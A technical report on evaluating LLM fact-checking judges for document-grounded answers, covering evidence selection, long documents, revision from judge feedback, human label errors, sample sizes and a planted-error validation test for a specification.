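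Letting a program overturn verdicts with poor citations is riskier. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a rule that changed "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" unless the judge had marked at least one passage as pointing the same way. They added other rules, including a second review of claims that report what somebody said. On 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking collection, the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

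Most of the loss came from the review of reported statements. The word "declared" triggered it on a claim about the date of a county's first coronavirus case, and "states" triggered it on "35% of revenue goes to states". The rule about matching passages was closer to neutral. Across all 293 claims in the study, it overturned nine verdicts, three of which were correct. In five cases, the judge's reasoning and marked passages correctly pointed to "refuted", but the judge entered "supported". A mismatch like this is a good reason to ask the judge again. The loss would be smaller in a document check, where "refuted" and "not enough information" both lead to a flag.

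*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tests a more elaborate use of quotations. Two model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, and a program confirms that each quotation appears in the passage. Another call then decides what the quotation establishes, without knowing which side proposed it. When this procedure reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the single judge's. This raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195 out of 300. Asking the original judge five times with the passages in different orders gave 196 at a similar cost. The checked quotations were no more accurate than repetition, but they leave a record that a reader can inspect.

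### Checked assertions in place of the document

Some test sets include a correct answer written by a person, which can be shown to the judge instead of a long document. Kumar and colleagues found that this made the judge less accurate on news summaries. With only the article, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 76.9%. With only a correct reference summary, it scored 55.2%, slightly below the 56.5% it scored with neither text. With both, it scored 61.8%. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so the judge flagged true sentences that the reference left out.

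The result was different for questions with one correct answer, where the reference answer gave 91.9% and the supporting text gave 85.2%. Part of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats it.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* also withholds the document from its three judges, but it avoids the problem with reference summaries. Experts write short assertions that a good answer should contain and check each one against the source file. The judges then see the user's question, one assertion and the model's answer, and decide only whether the answer states the assertion. They don't check whether anything else in the answer is supported, so an extra true sentence can't cause a false alarm.

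The judge also misses an extra false sentence for the same reason. If the assertion is "the limit is 100 requests per minute per key", an answer that states this correctly and adds that old keys still work will pass, even if nothing in the specification supports the addition. Assertions can therefore replace the document when the aim is to test whether an answer contains known facts and somebody has checked those facts against the document's current version. This suits a company that asks each new model the same questions about its manual. Preparing the assertions takes considerable work, since the benchmark's harder part has 5,414 of them for 120 questions. The judge needs the document to check a finished conversation, because nobody knows in advance what the model will claim.

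### Once every judge has the documents

All three designs in this report already give the judge the source, so the largest effect in Kumar and colleagues' study doesn't favour any of them. Tests with identical evidence show how much the choice of judge still matters. Pavlíček and colleagues, in their study of where errors arise, gave ten open-weight judges the same passages for each of the 293 claims. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, from 60% to 80% on its harder successor, FEVER 2.0, and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, and no judge was best on all three.

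The team's other study, on 300 new AVeriTeC claims, shows where such differences come from. Every judge received the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages about other claims. A "decided" verdict is any other than "not enough information".

| Judge | Correct, of 300 | Decided | Share of decided verdicts that are correct | Supported claims recognised, of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 72 |
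| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 44 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 19 |

The judges were about equally reliable when they reached a verdict, but some reached one much less often. In a document check, their false-alarm rates would range from 31% for the smallest model to 82% for Nemotron. These are small models with extended reasoning switched off, and a prompt that requires less certainty might narrow the gap. Still, a user would find one judge useful and another almost useless, even though all four read the same text.

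The evidence a judge reads can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced small stores of relevant passages with full collections, accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. These drops are similar to the gaps between the best and worst of the ten judges. The full collections were far larger than any manual, with more than 20 million passages for Wikipedia alone, so searching a user's own documents should reduce accuracy less.

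Nearly all the loss on the two Wikipedia sets came from claims people labelled "not enough information". The pipeline was right on 49 of these 65 claims with the small stores and on 14 with the full collection. The small stores often contained nothing about a claim's subject, while the full collection contained related text from which the judge usually drew a definite conclusion. The same risk arises with a specification when a search for "old keys still work" finds a paragraph on creating keys. Only a wrong "supported" would be a miss, since a wrong "contradicted" still produces a flag.

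More searching didn't help much in either setting. With the small stores, the pipeline wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, and the judge had all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. The judge failed to decide on 15 of those 33, and the program's rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

### Long documents

The finding that 11% of the source is nearly enough comes from short sources. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), a study of checkers for long documents, uses RAGTruth only for its short-context test. For the rest, it had to build a new dataset whose documents average about 17,500 tokens.

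In a long contract, the sentences most similar to a claim may also leave out a distant definition or exception, such as the separate limit for search requests. If a clause bans sharing "Confidential Information" and a definition twenty pages earlier includes price lists in that term, a search for sentences about sharing may find only the clause.

Showing the whole document avoids this problem, but the judge may then overlook the decisive sentence. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues placed evidence at different points in unrelated text for *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026). When the evidence came first, Llama 3.1 70B was right on 83% or 84% of claims from one dataset at every length they tried. When it came 70% of the way through, accuracy was 83% in a prompt of about 2,000 tokens and 64% in one of about 8,000. Accuracy varied less with Qwen3 32B,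 a newer model. The unrelated text was an encyclopedia article about llamas, which is probably easier to ignore than the other clauses of a contract.

*LongNovel* (2026) tested stronger judges on much longer texts. Each judge read part of one or more novels and a summary of up to 1,500 words, and decided whether the summary contained errors. The table gives balanced accuracy by approximate length in tokens.

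| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Majority of these three | 82.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 82.0% |

Claude lost accuracy as the text grew, while DeepSeek didn't. The gap between them grew from 3 points at 16,000 tokens to 16 points at 100,000. The two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, so each accuracy figure there is uncertain by about 7 to 9 points, but the gap is probably real. The panel did no better than DeepSeek alone at these lengths. For a user with a very long document, a judge's accuracy at that length is more useful than its average accuracy on short texts.

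Selecting passages helped some judges and harmed others. *LongNovel* also tried splitting each summary into pieces of about 75 characters, matching each piece to a part of the novel, and passing the summary only if every piece passed. At 64,000 tokens, the older DeepSeek-v3's score fell from 68% to 51%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 81% to 83%. As with finely split answers, every extra piece adds a chance of a false alarm, which matters less to a user who wants a separate verdict on each claim.

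Small judges have more to gain from reading only selected passages. Subramanian had judges choose between two replies to a long text. Kev-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, matched the large language models at 4,000 tokens with 78% accuracy, but lost about 20 points at 8,000. GPT-5.6's accuracy barely changed with length. Some other decision models rejected the longest texts.

Existing tools differ in how much of the source they give the judge. *RefVerifier* (2026), which checks citations in scientific manuscripts, by default gives a model the full text of the cited paper and has it find the relevant passages and reach a verdict in one call. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) selects five 15-sentence chunks for each claim, because reading every document in full costs too much and adds noise. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses an agent to determine which key facts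 a summary should cover for legal cases of more than 100,000 tokens. The agent used at least 36% fewer tokens than reading everything at once or chunk by chunk, with competitive results.

For a specification of a few thousand tokens, the simplest choice is to show the judge all of it. For a longer document, the pipeline can show the nearest passages, the text around them and the relevant definitions, placed at the start or end of the prompt. If missing an exception would have serious consequences, a judge that has done well on documents of that length should also read the whole document.

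### Letting the model revise its answers

After a check, a user may want to send the flags back to the first model for a corrected answer. Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when small open models revise their work based on a judge's reports. They scored the results with an exact checker or an answer key, in one case helped by an entailment model.

| Situation | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
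|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Revised on reports from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Revised on reports from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Told exactly which items had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction-following tasks, the uninformed judge saw none of the instructions, and its reports left the answers worse than no report at all. Two more rounds lowered the score further. Withholding all the instructions is an unusually severe handicap, but the score still fell by 8 points when the judge saw the user's request without the detailed requirements. On question-answering tasks, the judge saw the question but not the supporting text, as many deployed judges do, and its reports did no more harm than simply asking for a revision.

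Giving a judge the material doesn't guarantee an improvement either. With the same material, Gemini's reports raised the share of questions answered correctly by only about 1 percentage point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by about 16.

False alarms cause much of the damage in revision. With reports from the uninformed judge, the models fixed 90 failed requirements and broke 331 that they had met. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of changes elsewhere. Most of the flags in the 1,000-claim example are wrong, so sending them all back would risk spoiling correct answers. The user should check the flags against the cited passages and send back only the real errors. The pipeline should then check the entire revised answer, including the claims that passed the first time.

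## Can human labels show which design is better?

In many comparisons, the designs' scores differed by about a point. FaithJudge's panel of three scored 0.9 points higher on average than the best single judge, and GauntletScore scored 0.37 points higher than its strongest reader. These scores depend on human labels for the claims, and people mislabel more than one claim in a hundred.

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two judges, because real label errors cluster on difficult claims and a judge that tends to err in the same way as the annotators gains from them. Random errors would do little harm. If a share e of the labels were wrong, whatever the claim, a judge with true accuracy a would score a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 7% of labels wrong, judges with true accuracies of 82% and 80% would score 77.5% and 75.8%, so the gap would shrink slightly but the order would stay the same.

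### Wrong labels and ambiguous claims

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, 11 of which make up LLM-AggreFact, after removing claims too vague to check. Four language models judged each claim, and at least one disagreed with the human label on about 40% of them. Another model then reviewed the dissenting models' reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness, and kept a claim only if the reasoning passed all three reviews. This left 344 claims for people to inspect.

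Two of the researchers read each of these claims, taking about four minutes per claim. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second round, they classed 117 claims as mislabelled (6.7% of the 1,749 claims), 159 as ambiguous (9.1%) and 68 as errors by the models. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these shares to the original datasets, because they filtered the claims first and inspected only a fifth of those that remained.

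They sorted nearly all the ambiguous claims into four kinds:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | What the document contains | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | A photographer called only "Richardson" | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer |
| Linguistic | 30% | A betting company's statement that its tweet was a joke and meant no offence | The company apologised |
| Knowledge | 20% | A phonetic symbol for a sound in the Araona language | Araona has the Spanish ñ |
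| Numerical | 10% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

Specifications and contracts raise the same problems. A contract may refer to "the Supplier" where the model gives the company's name, and the model may round a specification's limit of 99.5 to 100. Two careful people could disagree about how to label either claim, so a judge's disagreement with the human label is weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

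Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the judges' ranking. The table shows the macro-F1 and rank of the five judges that ranked highest before these changes.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
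| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. This 4.9-point shift is larger than most of the differences between panels and single judges.

However, the method for finding wrong labels probably favoured some judges. A label could change only if one of the four models had given a different verdict, and every correction changed the label to that verdict. Wrong labels that matched all four models' verdicts therefore stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them. The readers also saw the model's reasoning before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT.

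This selection was so strong that o1 scored a macro-F1 of 9.4 on the ambiguous claims against their original labels, far worse than guessing. The set included these claims only because a strong model had disputed their labels, so a similar model was bound to disagree with most of the labels too.

The corrections also went mostly in one direction. The number of claims labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly, so lenient judges gained most. MiniCheck's fall may be partly real and partly a result of this procedure. Giving the readers a random sample of undisputed claims, without any model's reasoning, would help separate the two.

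### Errors that the annotators missed

Annotators can also overlook unsupported statements. RAGTruth, which supplies more than half of LLM-AggreFact's claims, seems to have many unmarked errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two annotators independently re-read 408 of RAGTruth's texts, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Two members of Yu's team then relabelled 2,675 texts and found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original labels had marked. The team tested its own detector on the new labels, so its judgement affected both.

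When annotators miss unsupported claims, the best judges lose points for catching them. Suppose annotators mark 50 unsupported claims in a set that contains 84. A perfect judge flags all 84, and 34 of those flags count as false alarms. A judge that flags only the 50 claims the annotators marked gets a perfect score.

Long documents make such oversights likely. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set with sources of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, its annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence.

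Labels written by a model are cheaper than human labels but can badly distort the comparison. An LLM judge given a few worked examples agreed with the human labels on 73.8% of answers. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model's repeated answers agree, matched them on 75.7%. Chen and colleagues then replaced the human labels with verdicts from a second LLM judge, which had much the same prompt but no examples. Those verdicts matched the human labels on only 74.9% of answers, yet the first judge's score rose to 93.0% because it resembled the judge that produced them, while SelfCheckGPT's fell to 74.7%. When Chen and colleagues instead flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the first judge scored 65.6%, close to the 66.7% that the formula for random errors gives.

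### Do labels for a whole answer match labels for its sentences?

Most test sets have one human label for each summary or answer. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole text unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators follow this rule or accept a text that is mostly right. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They combined each model's verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean, and compared both with the human labels. The minimum follows the strict rule because one failed sentence makes it 0, while the mean gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one failed sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

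The mean correlated better than the minimum with the human labels for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. The gap was clearest on HaluEval, where Qwen3-32B had correlations of 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. But a model wrote HaluEval's faulty texts on request, so its labels reflect how each text was made and are weak evidence of how people read. On the other benchmark where the mean did better for all five models, the gaps were mostly within the margin of error.

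Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that the judges make mistakes. One false alarm can change the minimum but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues had a person label 492 sentences to check for this, and found that the judges' error rates were low enough for the test to remain valid.

Their direct audit is more convincing. In each benchmark, they looked for summaries labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found 61 unsupported. Some summaries labelled faithful therefore do contain errors, though the audit can't show how many there are in total.

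Labeling whole answers makes strict judges look worse than they are. A judge that finds the one bad sentence in a long answer is counted as raising a false alarm if the annotator accepted the answer as a whole. FACTS Grounding tested its judges against whole-answer labels, so some of the false alarms it counted may be correct flags. For a document check, people should label each claim separately.

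### How teams validate judges on their own material

Published labels may not suit a team's documents, so some teams label a sample of their own. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) checked 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with YouTube videos as its sources. Three judge models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. Two annotators first labelled the same 49 claims, agreeing on 87.8% of them, and then labelled separate samples of about 100 claims each.

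| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 | Claims flagged in the full set, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 3.8% to 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 12.2% to 18.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

Grok was lenient, missing 14 unsupported claims and raising 6 false alarms in the first sample. GPT-5.2 was stricter and raised 12 false alarms in that sample. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute these mainly to its low tolerance for overstatement. GPT-5.2's agreement with the human labels differed by 12 points between the two annotators, which is more than the gap between the best and worst judges with either annotator (10 points with the first and 5 with the second). The annotators labelled different claims, so their standards may explain only part of the 12-point difference.

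The samples can't show whether Gemini or GPT-5.2 is closer to the truth on the full set, because half of each sample came from claims that Gemini had flagged, and Gemini flags only about 5% of all claims. Both models agreed with the second annotator on about 95% of the sampled claims, yet GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims overall. The second annotator's sample included only 50 claims that Gemini had passed. None of them was unsupported, but zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, Gemini would be missing more than half of all the errors.

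In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose judges for a benchmark of questions about documents averaging 51 pages, based on the judges' agreement with human labels and their cost. To check whether a model's final answer matched the reference answer, they compared five judges on 150 items. Accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 97.3%. They chose Qwen3.6-Plus, the most accurate, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only two fewer items right at about a seventeenth of the cost. To check whether a model had marked the right region of a page, they chose GPT-5.5, which got three more of 190 items right than Qwen3.6-Plus at 15 times the cost.

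With differences this small, the cheaper judge is usually the sensible choice. The evidence was clearer on a third task, comparing separate facts, where Qwen agreed with people on 95.4% of items and the other four judges on 90.7% to 91.5%. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89 for final answers, 0.61 for facts and 0.53 for page regions. A gap of a few points between judges means less when people disagree this often about the right label.

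A team that adjusts its prompt until the judge matches the labels also needs fresh labels for the final test. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) adjusted a prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 540 labelled texts and set aside 108 others. DeepSeek's agreement with people, measured by a version of kappa for rating scales, was 0.555 on the 540 texts and 0.350 on the 108. With the same prompt, Kimi K3's agreement was 0.712 and 0.711.

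The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. Kochelka and colleagues measured whether models describe false data less faithfully than true data. The effect was more than three times as large with DeepSeek as the judge than with Kimi. A judge that is harsher on one type of answer than another could similarly distort a comparison of checking designs.

### How many labelled claims a comparison needs

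Suppose one design misses 10% of unsupported claims and another misses 15%. A user wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% significance test. If both designs check the same claims, the number of unsupported claims required is roughly

n = 7.85 × D ÷ d²,

where d is the difference in miss rates (0.05) and D is the share of unsupported claims that exactly one design misses. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the 80% chance. If the misses are unrelated, D is 0.22. With a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli found between judges, D falls to 0.134.

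| Test | Unsupported claims needed | All claims, if 5% are unsupported | All claims, if 22% are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each design checks different claims | 1,370 | 27,400 | 6,200 |
| Same claims, unrelated misses | 690 | 13,800 | 3,100 |
| Same claims, correlation of 0.4 | 420 | 8,400 | 1,900 |

When judges make the same errors, a panel is less useful, but this comparison requires less labelling because the designs differ on fewer claims. It is still impractical for most users, since labelling 8,400 claims at four minutes each would take one person 560 hours.

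Labelling only the claims on which the designs disagree saves most of this work. If each design also raises false alarms on 10% of supported claims, with the same correlation, the designs would disagree on about 920 of the 8,400 claims, which would take 61 hours to label. Labelling these claims shows which design misses fewer errors, but it doesn't find the errors that both miss.

Wrong labels also do more damage when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and annotators wrongly mark 2% of the supported claims as unsupported. That adds 19 claims to the 50. A judge with a 10% false-alarm rate will correctly pass about 17 of the 19, and each pass will be scored as a miss. The two designs, which actually miss 10% and 15% of unsupported claims, would then appear to miss 32% and 36%.

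Fewer labels are enough to test a less demanding claim. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a model can stand in for human annotators. Its result usually stabilized at about 100 items with three annotations each, though it took more items where people disagreed more. The test requires a model to be about as good as a person, which is a much looser standard than being five points better than another judge.

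Judges can also reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate how often the first model makes unsupported claims. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a judge rate everything and people rate a sample, then using the human ratings to correct the judge's result. It recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the gain in precision becomes worthwhile once the squared correlation between judge and human labels reaches about 0.4. At that level, 100 human labels combined with the judge's ratings give an estimate about as precise as 150 human labels alone.

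The judge in the 1,000-claim example, with 20% misses and 10% false alarms, doesn't reach this level. Its squared correlation with the correct labels is 0.20 when 5% of claims are unsupported and 0.49 when half are.

### A test for one specification and no labels

A user with one specification can't rank designs that are a few points apart, but can find out whether a design is bad enough to reject. The test uses planted errors and a sample of answers that people label blind.

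For the first part, the user takes about 100 claims that the model made about the specification and confirms that each is supported. This check is needed because text that looks correct often contains errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found material discrepancies in all 98 clinical notes that they had hoped to use as correct references. The user then makes a second version of each claim with one error in it. If the claim is "the limit is 100 requests per minute per key", the user could change the number or drop "per key". In other claims, the user could replace "should" with "must" or substitute a rule from last year's version of the specification. The judge receives both versions of every claim, in mixed order and in separate requests.

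Someone other than the person who wrote each change should confirm that it makes the claim unsupported. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their check. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. In a specification, an altered claim may still be true under an exception in another chapter.

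A flag should count as a catch only if the judge gives the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this rule for planted references to outdated clauses, where the judge must identify the replaced clause and report that it is no longer in force. A decision model gives no reasons, so the user can instead compare its verdicts on the claim with and without the planted error. If it flags both versions, it has probably not detected the error.

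Results should be reported separately for each type of error. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 75% of absurd insertions in a set of documents but only half of the reversed meanings and half of the typing errors. When given large batches of documents, it found 2.8% of the planted errors and reported others that didn't exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". The test should therefore use the same batch size as the real check.

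Omissions are especially hard for judges to detect. Fox and colleagues tested how often eight judge designs' scores picked out a flawed note from a pair containing it and its correct version. Guessing would succeed half the time. The designs succeeded on 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but on only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. A dropped "per key" is a smaller omission than a missing medical finding, but a user who tests a judge only by planting wrong numbers won't learn whether it notices the dropped phrase.

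Planted errors can't show how many real errors a judge will miss. One detector that Chen and colleagues trained had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval's planted errors but at most 67.1% on the two sets of real errors it was tested on. Planted errors also can't show whether a judge shares the first model's misreadings, a limit that applied to Song's test of second reviewers too. If a judge misses 10 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 6% to 17%, so 100 errors are too few to distinguish it reliably from a judge that misses 15, though enough to rule out one that misses 40.

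The second part uses real claims. Suppose the user has 1,000 claims from several conversations, and the design flagged 135 and passed 865. The user draws 50 flagged claims and 50 passed claims at random, mixes them and removes the verdicts. Two people then label each claim separately against the specification, and may answer "ambiguous". This takes about 13 hours in total. They should compare answers only after both have finished, and record how often they agreed at first.

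This sample gives a useful estimate of how many flags are right. If 15 of the 50 sampled flags are right, the interval for the share of all flags that are right runs from 19% to 44%. Its estimate of misses is much less precise. If one of the 50 sampled passed claims is unsupported, the best estimate is 17 misses among the 865 passes, but the interval runs from 3 to 91. The sample also can't reveal errors that both readers overlook, such as a claim that conflicts with an exception neither of them found.

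The user should report the two parts separately, with misses and false alarms as counts. A report might read "missed 12 of 100 planted errors, 9 of them dropped conditions; 35 of 50 sampled flags were wrong; 1 of 50 sampled passes was unsupported". One accuracy figure would hide the weakness with dropped conditions, the most useful finding here. If the user changes the prompt or threshold to fix that weakness, the next test needs new claims. The results apply only to this specification and these versions of the judges. After a provider updates a model, the user can repeat the planted-error test with little work because the labelled claims already exist.
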